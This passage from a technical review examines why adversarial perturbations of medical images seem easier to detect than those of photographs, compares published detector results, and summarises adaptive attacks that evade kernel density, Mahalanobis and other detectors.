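Here $x_j$ is an image and $y_j$ is its label, 0 or 1. The numerator is 1 when two images have different labels and 0 when they have the same one, so $\hat{K}$ is 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. $\hat{K}$ was typically about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for radiology and $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for the other images, so the distance was about two and a half times smaller in radiology. Konz and Mazurowski find this unsurprising, since one small tumour changes the label of an entire breast MRI. The values for skin images often fell between those of the two groups.

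This supports the claim that disease makes only a small difference to a medical image. It gives weaker support to the claim that clean scans cluster tightly, because it depends on a single closest pair and measures distances between pixels instead of features. Konz and Mazurowski also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each set, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. The values for medical and non-medical images overlapped, so medical images are not consistently less varied than photographs. If a network represents them more simply, the reason may be what the network has learned to detect.

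Similarity between healthy and diseased scans could also make attacks harder to detect, because an attacker would need only a small, less conspicuous change to make one resemble the other. Konz and Mazurowski used label sharpness to explain why medical classifiers are easy to fool, but did not study detection. Homogeneity can explain easy detection only if attacks miss the nearby clean scans of the other diagnosis or overshoot them.

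### Why every step pulls the same way

In 2020, Yao and colleagues found a possible reason why attacks do this. They proved that when a classifier chooses between two diagnoses, every step of an ordinary attack moves the penultimate-layer features in the same direction. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the proof in more detail and extends part of it to classifiers with more than two categories.

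Let diagnosis 0 be healthy and diagnosis 1 diseased, and suppose that the attacker wants the classifier to call a healthy scan diseased. The classifier converts its two scores, $l_0$ and $l_1$, into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{e^{l_0} + e^{l_1}}$$

The attacker tries to reduce the loss $J = -\log p_1$, which is small when the classifier is confident that the scan is diseased. Differentiating with respect to the scores gives

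$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial l_0} = p_0, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l_1} = p_1 - 1$$

Each score is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations. A small increase in the activation $z_i$ therefore raises $l_0$ by $w_{i0}$ times that amount and $l_1$ by $w_{i1}$ times that amount. Adding the two effects, and using $p_0 = 1 - p_1$, gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_0 w_{i0} - p_0 w_{i1} = (1 - p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

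The weights stay fixed during an attack, so only the factor $1 - p_1$ changes, and it is always positive and the same for every activation. To reduce the loss, each step pushes up the activations that count more towards disease than towards health and pushes down the rest, and the relative strength of these pushes stays the same from step to step.

The CW attack works on the difference between the two scores, $l_0 - l_1$. The gradient of this difference with respect to $z_i$ is $w_{i0} - w_{i1}$, which points the same way. This may be why Ma and colleagues' detectors recognised attacks they had not been trained on.

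As the classifier's confidence in the wrong diagnosis grows, $1 - p_1$ shrinks towards zero, and the gradient shrinks with it. But BIM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which does not change when the gradient is multiplied by a small positive number. These attacks therefore keep taking full-sized steps after the diagnosis has flipped, until they run out of steps or reach the perturbation budget.

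For example, suppose there are three activations, with weight differences $w_{i1} - w_{i0}$ of 2, −1 and 1. Clean diseased scans have mean activations of (2, 1.5, 1.5), and each activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A healthy scan starts at (1, 2, 1), and its disease score is 1.5 below its health score. For simplicity, let each step move the activations by a quarter of the weight differences, or (0.5, −0.25, 0.25).

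| Steps | Activations | Probability of disease | Distance from the centre of clean diseased scans, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 1) | 18% | 4.9 |
| 1 | (1.5, 1.75, 1.25) | 50% | 2.4 |
| 2 | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | 82% | 0 |
| 4 | (3, 1, 2) | 98.9% | 4.9 |
| 8 | (5, 0, 3) | 99.997% | 14.7 |

If the activations follow a bell curve, 99% of clean diseased scans lie within 3.4 standard deviations of the centre. After two steps the classifier gives the wrong diagnosis, but the perturbed scan sits exactly where a typical diseased scan would, so a feature-space detector would not flag it. After four steps the scan is outside the normal range, and after eight it is far outside. The direction was the same throughout, so it does not by itself determine whether the attack is detectable.

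### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem therefore does not prove that features leave the clean range. It also describes only the pull on the features. An attacker can change only the pixels, and the layers between the pixels and the features may not move the features in exactly the direction of that pull.

Yao and colleagues therefore checked how features move during an attack. In the two-diagnosis classifier, the activations with larger weight differences did rise more. They also attacked a ResNet-50 that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories, and used cosine similarity to compare the changes in its 2,048 penultimate activations at different steps of BIM. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. It was 0.984 between steps 8 and 10, but only 0.675, an angle of about 48 degrees, between steps 2 and 10. The direction of change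 shifted considerably in the early steps and was nearly constant later.

Some turning is to be expected with ten categories. If the attacker aims for category $c$, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k (w_{ik} - w_{ic})$$

The probabilities $p_k$ of the other categories change relative to one another during the attack, so an activation can be pulled up at one step and down at another. The only activations certain never to be pulled down are those whose weight for the target category is at least as large as their weight for every other category. For the CIFAR-10 category that Yao and colleagues examined, 159 of the 2,048 activations met this condition. Among those, the similarity between steps 2 and 10 was higher, at 0.830.

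The result also applies to photographs, as Yao and colleagues state in the 2023 paper. A classifier that tells cats from dogs has the same kind of fixed direction as one that tells healthy lungs from diseased ones. The theorem is stronger for the typical medical test than for the typical photograph test only because medical classifiers often have two categories, while photograph classifiers have ten or more.

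Yao and colleagues separately measured how far features leave the clean range. They divided each penultimate activation by its highest value on any clean image in the sample, so a result above 1 is outside that range. They then recorded the highest value for each image and the spread of its values. Both were much greater for adversarial images than for clean ones, and they grew with the perturbation budget. Beyond a budget of 4/256, the activations kept rising under BIM but stopped rising under CW because CW, unlike BIM, stops increasing the wrong diagnosis's lead once it reaches a set margin.

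These results suggest that ordinary attacks are easy to detect partly because they go too far, like the eight-step attack in the example, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues set the CW margin to the average gap between the two highest scores in each dataset, so CW should not make the classifier much more confident than it is on a clean image. Their kernel density detector still had an AUC of 99.5% against CW on retinal photographs.

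A model can classify a perturbed scan with normal confidence even when the scan's features are abnormal. In the three-activation example, a scan at (3, 3.5, 1.5) has the same 82% probability of disease as the typical diseased scan, but lies 8.9 standard deviations from the centre. If real CW images resemble this one, the attack has also moved the features in ways that the fixed direction cannot explain, into combinations that clean scans do not show.

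Results on photographs also make it harder to explain the difference by direction alone. On CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues again found that attacks quickly pushed some activations beyond the range seen on clean images. If attacks on photographs produce outliers too, medical images and photographs must differ in this respect only by degree.

### How far the features move

Yao and colleagues ran what they call a stress test to compare how far an attack can shift a network's activations on medical and natural images. They changed BIM's goal from causing a wrong diagnosis to maximizing the average activation of a chosen layer, and in a second version to minimizing it. They ran both versions with a perturbation budget of 1/256 on ResNet-50 classifiers for retinal photographs and for CIFAR-10, at three layers of increasing depth.

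| Images | Layer | Clean average | Pushed down | Pushed up | Factor of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 36 | 0.0475 | 0.0322 | 0.0842 | 1.8 |
| Retina | 45 | 0.1910 | 0.0839 | 0.7306 | 3.8 |
| Retina | 48 | 0.3750 | 0.0980 | 2.0480 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 0.0366 | 0.0312 | 0.0432 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45 | 0.1660 | 0.1360 | 0.2030 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48 | 0.1900 | 0.1480 | 0.2640 | 1.4 |

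At the deepest of these layers, the same perturbation budget raised the average activation more than fivefold on retinal photographs but by only 39% on CIFAR-10. The two networks responded fairly similarly at layer 36, but the retinal network amplified the disturbance much more in later layers.

Together with the fixed direction, this gives the most complete explanation so far. All ordinary attacks pull features one way, and the features of medical images travel further for the same change in the pixels. In the three-activation example, a network whose features moved only a quarter as far per step would need eight steps to reach the point that the original attack reached in two, and that point is in the middle of the clean diseased scans. The explanation also predicts that attacks on photographs should become easier to detect as the budget grows. They did on CIFAR-10, where doubling the budget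 from 8/256 to 16/256 raised the AUC of the kernel density detector from 76.4% to 87.5%. (Sensitive features can also help an attacker who wants to hide, since they are as easy to push back as to push out.)

The difference in image size seriously weakens the comparison with CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Yao and colleagues resized their medical images to 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, about 87 times as many. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many tiny changes add up, which implies that the larger image should be more sensitive to them, whatever it shows. If the network received the CIFAR-10 images at their original size, some of the gap is due to image size rather than medical content.

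Yao and colleagues (2023) attacked a classifier of three-dimensional brain scans with perturbation budgets of at most 0.2/256, and found it easier to fool than their classifiers of two-dimensional images. When they halved the resolution of the scans along each axis, leaving an eighth as many values, the classifier became considerably harder to fool. They suggest that having more input values makes a classifier easier to fool, though the brain classifier also used a different network from the others.

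In the same paper, Yao and colleagues repeated the stress test with chest X-rays as a second medical set and ImageNet as a second set of photographs, again with a budget of 1/256. ImageNet allows a better comparison because researchers usually feed its photographs to ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 pixels, close to the 256 by 256 that the 2023 paper used for flat medical images. The features of the medical images still changed more than those of either set of photographs, so image size is unlikely to explain the entire difference.

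But the stress test measures how far features can move, while detection depends on how far they move relative to their normal spread. A fivefold rise in an average activation is conspicuous if clean retinal photographs all have averages near 0.375, but much less so if they range from 0.1 to 2. The test's perturbations were also designed to produce the largest possible activation, whereas those a detector faces are designed to cause a wrong diagnosis. And the classifiers were trained on different tasks and different images, so a ResNet-50 trained to answer one yes-or-no question about retinas may amplify small disturbances more than one trained to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, even if retinal photographs are no more fragile than other images.

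## Whether the difference lies in medical images or in the experiments

The experiments on medical images and photographs differ in the network, the number of categories, the image size and the strength of the attack. Any of these differences could make perturbations easier to detect, regardless of what the images show.

### The photograph results behind the comparison

The detection scores below 80% that Ma and colleagues cite for photographs come from their own 2018 study and one by Feinman and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, each group trained a small 12-layer network that classified 83% to 85% of clean images correctly, instead of adapting a ResNet-50. The photographs were also much smaller than the medical images, and the networks sorted them into ten categories instead of two.

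Other detectors' scores against BIM also depended on when the attack stopped. Feinman and colleagues combined kernel density with an estimate of the network's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUC of 81% when BIM stopped at the first wrong answer and 95% when it kept going. In the 2018 study by Ma and colleagues, local intrinsic dimensionality went from 82.5% to 99.8% in the same comparison. The photographs, network and detection method were the same, but the attack that kept going made changes about seven times as large (3.39 against 0.48, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes).

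Detection depends on more than the size of the changes, though. The 2018 study also ran CW in its original form, without a fixed budget. Its changes were even smaller, at 0.37, yet local intrinsic dimensionality scored 98.9% against it. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) then reported limits to the measure on CIFAR-10 when varying how confident the attack made the network in its wrong answer.

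### The same network on both kinds of image

Yao and colleagues made the closest direct comparison, using BIM to attack two ResNet-50s, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on chest X-rays. They tested five detectors. One measures the Mahalanobis distance at every layer, which is the same spread-adjusted distance from the centre that Li and Zhu's detector uses. Two others, an SVM and a neural network, learn from the features of clean and adversarial images. The detectors' AUCs, in per cent, were as follows.

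| Detector | CIFAR-10, budget 8/256 | CIFAR-10, budget 16/256 | Chest X-ray, budget 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 76.4 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 80.8 | 90.3 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.4 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SVM | 96.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Neural network | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

With a budget of 8/256 on the photographs, the gap between medical images and photographs is 23.6 points for kernel density but only 0.2 points for the neural network. Ma and colleagues wrote that the features of adversarial photographs are quite similar to those of clean ones, citing the two earlier papers, but neither paper trained a detector on the raw activations. The SVM and the neural network did learn from activations, and they clearly separated adversarial images from clean ones on photographs too.

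How much easier perturbed X-rays are to detect also depends on the perturbation budgets compared. Yao and colleagues report that attacks need a budget of at least 8/256 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5/256 on chest X-rays to succeed 95% of the time. The X-ray attack had twice that minimum, so the fairer comparison is with CIFAR-10 at 16/256. Perturbed X-rays are then still easier to detect, but by much less than in the original comparison. The gap is 12.5 points for kernel density, about 10 for local intrinsic dimensionality and at most 1 for the other three.

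### Attacks that go further than they need to

Ma and colleagues probably gave their attacks room to keep pushing the features after the diagnosis had flipped. PGD with a budget of 0.3/255 cut the accuracy of their chest X-ray classifier from 94% to 0.56%, but their main attack results use 1/255, more than three times as much. If the detection tests also used 1/255, PGD could reach that limit in 10 of its 20 steps, since each step was a tenth of the budget.

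In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) measured how much the budget affects detection on photographs. They studied AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that researchers usually run at 8/255. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break the network's feature maps into coarse and fine patterns, then a random forest to detect unusual pattern strengths. They trained and tested it on ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 pixels across. AutoAttack fooled the classifier on at least 98% of the images at every budget.

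| Budget | Adversarial images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 99.7% | 3% |
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 7% |
| 2/255 | 99% | 21% |
| 1/255 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.5/255 | 86% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the F1 scores that Lorenz and colleagues report, assuming equal numbers of clean and adversarial test images. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, an attack on photographs was almost as easy to detect as the attacks on medical images. At 0.5/255, the attack still fooled the classifier, but the detector wrongly flagged more than half of the clean images.

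Lorenz and colleagues also tried two attacks that look for the smallest successful change. One was the form of CW that limits the total size of the perturbation, and the other was DeepFool, which moves an image just across the boundary between two categories. On the same photographs, the detector caught 47% of the CW images while flagging 47% of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. It did no better against DeepFool. (*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, gives AutoAttack's detectability as one reason to test with FGSM and PGD instead, but at 8/255 this detector caught those two just as easily.)

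Watson and Al Moubayed used the same form of CW on chest X-rays, but their kernel density detector detected it about as well as it detected PGD. CW's smaller perturbations therefore can't explain why the detector was far from perfect.

Overshoot probably doesn't explain the whole difference between medical images and photographs either. On the ImageNet photographs, a budget of 1/255 was at least twice what AutoAttack needed, much like the budget in Yao and colleagues' X-ray test. But the Fourier detector flagged 38% of clean photographs, while all five of Yao and colleagues' detectors separated attacked X-rays from clean ones perfectly. Lorenz and colleagues also tested celebrity portraits, which vary less than most photographs. At 128 pixels and 1/255, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on 98% of them, but the detector caught only 59% while flagging 36% of the clean ones. These comparisons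 suggest that medical images are easier to protect, though the networks and detectors also differed.

### Image size and the number of categories

Adversarial perturbations can also be easier to detect in larger images. Lorenz and colleagues shrank the same portraits to 32, 64 and 128 pixels across and trained a hair-colour classifier at each size. Against PGD at 8/255, the detector missed 9% of the adversarial portraits and flagged 8% of the clean ones at 32 pixels, but made no mistakes at 128 pixels. Part of the gap between CIFAR-10 and medical scans could therefore come from image size alone.

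The effect of the number of categories is harder to judge, because Ma and colleagues ran the detectors only on two-category tasks. They also trained chest X-ray classifiers with three and four categories, but used them only to study attacks. PGD at 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.56% with two categories and 0.08% with four.

Yao and colleagues tested detectors on brain CT scans classified into four possible causes of a haemorrhage. Against ordinary attacks, every detector they report had an AUC of 100%, so attacks can be easy to detect even when the classifier has more than two categories. But these scans were three-dimensional and contained far more values than a photograph, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the number of categories from that of image size. It also doesn't show how easily attacks would be detected with a classifier that distinguishes only two kinds of photograph.

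### Small training sets and weak classifiers

Small training sets can't be the main reason for the difference, although medical classifiers often learn from few images and a network that has memorised them might react strangely to perturbations. Ma and colleagues trained on more retinal photographs than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, while Yao and colleagues had fewer than 3,000, and detectors did very well in both studies.

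A more plausible explanation is that the networks are too large for the task. Ma and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of medical classifiers mostly to the use of very large networks for simple tasks. If this also makes attacks easier to detect, then attacks on a large network trained on a simple photograph task should be easier to detect too.

The quality of the chest X-ray classifier is a more specific problem. It was 94% accurate on clean images, but its AUC for telling a collapsed lung from a healthy one was only 61%. If half the patients had been healthy, 94% accuracy would have required an AUC of at least 88%. One category must therefore have been much more common in the test set, and most of the classifier's accuracy must have come from recognising that category.

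This could make detection look easier than it is. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and that the classifier correctly labels 15 of these and 925 of the 940 healthy ones, for an accuracy of 94%. Ma and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, so the detector's test would contain the 940 clean X-rays that the classifier got right, 925 of them labelled healthy. A successful attack reverses every label, so 925 of the 940 adversarial X-rays would be labelled "collapsed lung".

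A detector could then flag every image with that label. It would catch 98.4% of the attacks, wrongly reject 1.6% of the clean images and have an AUC of 98.4%, without detecting any trace of a perturbation. Because the network computes its diagnosis from the penultimate activations, a detector trained on them could learn this shortcut. In a clinic, it would reject the images of nearly every patient whom the classifier labels as sick.

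Ma and colleagues do not give the mix of X-rays, so the size of this effect is unknown. The shortcut could explain a perfect score only if all the correctly classified clean X-rays had the same label. Detection can also be easy when the classifier is accurate. Yao and colleagues' retinal classifier misclassified only 7 of about 730 test images, and their kernel density detector still had an AUC of at least 98.8% against all four attacks in their main test. To rule out the shortcut, researchers could compare adversarial images only with clean images that received the same diagnosis.

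The tests on unfamiliar attacks have another weakness. Ma and colleagues trained the detector on perturbed versions of all their test scans, then evaluated it on the same scans perturbed by a different attack. The AUC was 100% in every case, but part of that success may come from the detector recognising scans it was trained on.

### Whether the smallest perturbations survive saving

If a clean image contains only whole brightness levels, saving it in the usual 8-bit format rounds away any change of less than half a level. This would therefore remove the attack that cut X-ray accuracy to 0.56%. When an attack can change pixels by up to 1/255, or one level, rounding erases a change of 0.4 levels but increases a change of 0.6 to a full level.

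Rounding can make attacks fail, as *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) points out, but an attacker can plan for it. Carlini and Wagner round their images and, if this weakens the attack, search nearby whole-number values for a version that works. *DMS* (2024) describes a method that uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

An attacker can also change fewer pixels, each by a full level. In a linear model, moving 30% of the pixels by one level has the same effect as moving all of them by 0.3 levels, if the chosen pixels have weights of average size. If the attacker picks the pixels with the largest weights, even fewer are needed. Saving the image would not remove these changes, but the attack's features may look different from those of the attacks in the detection tests. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues describe rounding their adversarial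 images before testing the detectors.

Many medical scanners record more than 256 gray levels. A 12-bit X-ray has 4,096, so a change of 0.3/255 of the full range is nearly five levels and isn't rounded away when the image is saved. This helps the attacker only if the hospital keeps the file at full bit depth until it reaches the classifier.

CT is more complicated, because its files usually store density in whole Hounsfield units and software then selects a range of them for display or analysis. If the range is 1,500 units wide, as is common for lungs, a change of 1/255 of the range is about six units. With a range of 80 units, which is common for brains, the same change is only a third of a unit, and rounding to whole units removes it. Konz and Mazurowski also note that because Hounsfield units have a physical meaning, someone who inspects the values closely could notice a perturbation.

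### An experiment that would separate the causes

Konz and Mazurowski have run most of the experiment that would settle this question, but they did not test any detectors. They trained six networks, including ResNet-50, on each of their radiology and non-medical image sets. Every task had two equally common categories, every image was 224 pixels across, and the training sets ranged from 500 to 1,750 images. They attacked the classifiers with FGSM at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The attacks typically did more damage to the medical classifiers, so a difference in vulnerability remained even when the network, image size and number of categories were the same.

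Adding detectors would also require controlling for task difficulty. Two random ImageNet categories are usually easy to tell apart, while a healthy scan and a diseased one can look almost the same. The photograph tasks should therefore include difficult pairs, such as two similar dog breeds, and the classifiers should be about equally accurate on clean images.

The attacks also need matching. For each image, the researchers could find the smallest budget that changes the classifier's answer, then attack with one, two and four times that budget. They should repeat the test with equal budgets for both kinds of image, and round the perturbed images' pixel values to the format in which a hospital would store them. If the gap in detection closes when every attack uses the same multiple of its smallest budget, unequal overshoot was the cause. If perturbed scans remain easier to detect when everything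 else matches, the explanation must lie in the images or in what networks learn from them.

To separate those two possibilities, researchers could repeat the experiment with a foundation model trained on medical images and a similar network trained on photographs. If attacks on scans were easier to detect only in the network trained on photographs, the cause would be the transfer from photographs to medical images. Newer work still relies on the original comparison. *LatAtk*, which presents an attack aimed at the diseased parts of medical images, cites Ma and colleagues for the claims that medical images are easier to attack and that the attacks are highly detectable.

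## What happens when the attacker tries to avoid detection

Almost all of the detectors described so far were tested against attacks that didn't try to evade them. Researchers have also designed attacks to evade detectors, first on photographs and later on medical images. These attacks got past nearly all of the detectors they targeted, usually without making the perturbation visible.

### The record on photographs

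In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or both. They first used their ordinary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and six of the ten detectors did much worse against it than their inventors had believed. They then adapted the attack to each detector so that it would both cause a wrong answer and get a clean score from the detector. The adapted attacks evaded all ten.

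One of the ten detectors was a neural network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, much like the trained detectors in the medical studies. It caught 99% of the images from simple attacks such as FGSM. It caught 81% of the images from CW, but only at a threshold that also flagged 28% of clean images. The adapted attack evaded it completely. This required perturbations about a third larger, but people still could not see them.

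To evade kernel density detection on handwritten digits, the attacker needed a perturbation nearly twice as large as before, big enough for people to start noticing it. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector failed even against the ordinary attack, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density score than the photographs they came from. Handwritten digits resemble one another far more than photographs do, and so do scans of the same organ, so it is possible that the detector would be harder to evade on medical images than on photographs.

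One detector for perturbed images of handwritten digits depended on a statistical difference that Carlini and Wagner traced to the border of the image, where pixels are nearly always zero in clean digits and slightly above zero in perturbed ones. An attacker might escape such a detector by leaving the border unchanged. Many retinal photographs and X-rays also have black margins, so a detector trained on perturbed scans could come to rely on those margins and have the same weakness.

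The most resistant of the ten detectors runs the image through the network several times with random parts switched off, and flags it if the predictions vary. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack. Their second attack searched for a wrong answer that would survive the random changes, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this attack needed perturbations about five times as large, though they were still invisible. The detector would have looked fairly secure if Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack.

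The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality had a similar history. Ma and colleagues tried to evade it in their 2018 study and never succeeded. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain that the gradient points the attacker in the wrong direction, because the measure depends on an image's nearest neighbours, which change as the image moves through feature space.

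Athalye and his co-authors avoided the problem by using an ordinary attack that makes the classifier very confident in its wrong answer. With a budget of about 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as clean, compared with 98% of the images that really were clean. This result counts against the idea that overshooting makes an attack easy to detect, since a very confident wrong answer is a kind of overshoot. But the detector had been trained on other attacks, which may partly explain why it failed. Ma and colleagues also told Athalye's team that they had not meant the measure as a defence.

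Later detectors did no better. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked four detectors that had appeared at leading conferences and that nobody had yet broken. One of them trains a classifier on a network's activations, as Ma and colleagues did with medical images. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range, and the detectors were set to flag 5% of clean images. Every attacked image produced the wrong answer the attacker had chosen, and none of the four detectors flagged any of these images.

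Bryniarski and colleagues argue that earlier adaptive attacks often failed because they wasted effort, for example by making an image look even cleaner to the detector while the classifier was still labelling it correctly. Their own attack works at each step only on the goal it has not yet met. Several detectors may therefore have seemed robust only because the adaptive attacks used to test them were inefficient.

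### Why a robust detector would be surprising

A new detector could still succeed where many have failed, but Tramèr gives a more general reason for doubt. He proves that anyone with a detector that resists every perturbation within some budget can use it to build a classifier that resists every perturbation within half that budget.

Suppose a detector is robust on a certain photograph for changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, meaning that it accepts the original and rejects any image within that range that would get a wrong label. An attacker then changes the photograph by up to 4 levels. If the detector accepts the altered photograph, its label is correct. If the detector rejects it, the defender searches all images within 4 levels of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is one of those images. Any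 image it finds is within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original, so its label is correct and the defender can use it.

The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. If valid messages differ enough for a receiver to detect up to 8 errors, the receiver can also correct up to 4 by choosing the nearest valid message.

A detector that was 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would therefore provide a classifier that was 90% robust at 4/255. The best classifier at the time was about 79% robust at 4/255. Tramèr ran this check on 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Those 12 include the original versions of three detectors used in medical studies.

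| Detector and images | Robust accuracy implied by the reported results | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with network uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, handwritten digits | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |

None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. More likely, most tested only a few fixed attacks and took the results as evidence about all attacks.

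Tramèr's proof does not show that any particular detector fails, and it leaves open that detectors could handle perturbations twice as large as classifiers can. The search it relies on is also far too slow to run on a real neural network. The implied classifier would therefore be a breakthrough only if robust classification remains hard even with unlimited computing time. Tramèr thinks it does, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, but he presents this as evidence, not proof.

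Defences with mathematical guarantees provide some support, because their robustness does not depend on which attacks someone tried. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and one such detector reaches 37% at 8/255. These results are close to what the proof predicts.

The argument is weaker at the tiny budgets common in medical studies, because it compares a detector with the best classifier at half the budget. With semi-supervised adversarial training, Li and colleagues' classifier for retinal cross-sections still classified 86.4% of scans correctly after PGD at about 1.3/255. The proof also shows that a robust classifier can be converted into a slow detector for twice the budget. If that 86.4% held against every attack, an equally robust detector at about 2.6/255 would be possible in principle.

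Saved images are a special case because two different 8-bit images always differ by at least one full intensity level in some pixel. No altered image therefore lies within half a level of the original. At a budget of 1/255, the proof yields a classifier that resists no changes, which gives no reason to doubt the detector. But in most of the medical experiments, the attacker could also change pixels by fractions of a level.

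### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector. It measures the same squared distance from the centre of the clean images as Li and Zhu's detector, but at every layer of the network. Logistic regression, trained on clean and adversarial images, then combines the distances.

The original version measures the distance from the mean of a category, whereas Yao and colleagues measure it from the mean of all training images. The choice of mean made little difference on CIFAR-10 in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020). Both versions had an AUC of 99.8% against BIM. Against CW, the original had 84.9% and the version with a single mean 82.3%.

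The 2018 paper also reports a test against an attacker who knows the detector. But this attacker generated meaningless images close to the centre of a category instead of slightly altering real photographs. The detector's success in telling these images from real ones is therefore poor evidence that it would catch a well-made perturbation.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a more demanding test on CIFAR-10, though it uses unusual adversarial images, which are heavily altered but keep the same label from the classifier. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images until the attack also moved their features closer to those of clean images. After that, the detector caught none of them, and a second detector fitted to separate data also caught none.

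### Hiding perturbed scans among clean ones

Yao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for medical images. It changes the diagnosis while pulling the scan's features at every layer towards those of a cluster of clean scans with the diagnosis the attacker wants. The attacker knows the classifier's weights and uses its training images, but does not know which detector is deployed. This attacker knows less than Athalye, Carlini and Wagner assume in their definition of an adaptive attack.

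This technique was added to several standard attacks and tested on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and brain CT scans. The table shows the results for PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/256.

| Images | Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Detection rate at 10% false alarms, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Kernel density | 99.4% | 73.4% | 13.2% |
| Retina | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.6% | 73.2% | 35.5% |
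| Retina | Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Retina | SVM | 99.8% | 23.1% | 0% |
| Retina | Neural network | 100% | 58.6% | 8.2% |
| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 100% | 82.3% | 50.5% |
| Chest X-ray | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 100% | 49.1% | 1.5% |
| Chest X-ray | Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray | SVM | 100% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray | Neural network | 100% | 33.7% | 0% |
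| Brain CT | Kernel density | 100% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Brain CT | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 100% | 49.3% | 23.1% |
| Brain CT | Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Brain CT | SVM | 100% | 75.5% | 51.5% |

The adaptive attack still produced the wrong diagnosis on 99.5% of the retinal photographs, 90.9% of the X-rays and all of the CT scans. Avoiding detection seems to have reduced the attack's success only on X-rays, where an ordinary attack succeeds about 95% of the time with half the budget.

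At a threshold that flags 10% of clean images, random guessing would also catch 10% of adversarial ones. On retinal photographs, kernel density caught 13.2% and the neural network 8.2%, so neither differed much from guessing. The retinal test set had only about 220 images, so a difference of a few points means little. The SVM and the neural network were trained only on ordinary attacks, and they might do better if trained on examples of the adaptive one.

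The detector that uses random switching, the most resistant one on non-medical photographs, also did poorly. It was weak even against ordinary PGD, with an AUC of 61.9% on retinal photographs and 49.2% on X-rays. It detected ordinary attacks on brain CT perfectly, but its AUC there fell to 43.7% against the adaptive attack.

### How much power kernel density kept

Kernel density performed best on chest X-rays, where it caught half of the adaptive PGD images. But when Yao and colleagues added the same technique to BIM, a nearly identical attack, kernel density caught only 6.8% of the X-rays. An attacker can choose whichever of the two works better.

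The attacker can also target kernel density directly. In another test by Yao and colleagues, an attack designed to produce both a wrong diagnosis and a high density score changed the diagnosis every time and cut the detector's AUC to 51.6% on retinal photographs and 58.2% on X-rays. An attacker can therefore push kernel density's AUC below the 73.4% shown in the table.

But the attack on kernel density barely affected some of the other detectors. On retinal photographs, the neural network detector still had an AUC of 95.0% against it, compared with 60.0% against Yao and colleagues' attack on all layers. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a hospital uses therefore has to compromise between them. A similar attack on local intrinsic dimensionality failed even against that detector, which kept an AUC of 93.4%. The cause may be the misleading gradient that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner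 described, in which case the high AUC reflects a weak attack more than a strong detector.

### Photographs under the same attack

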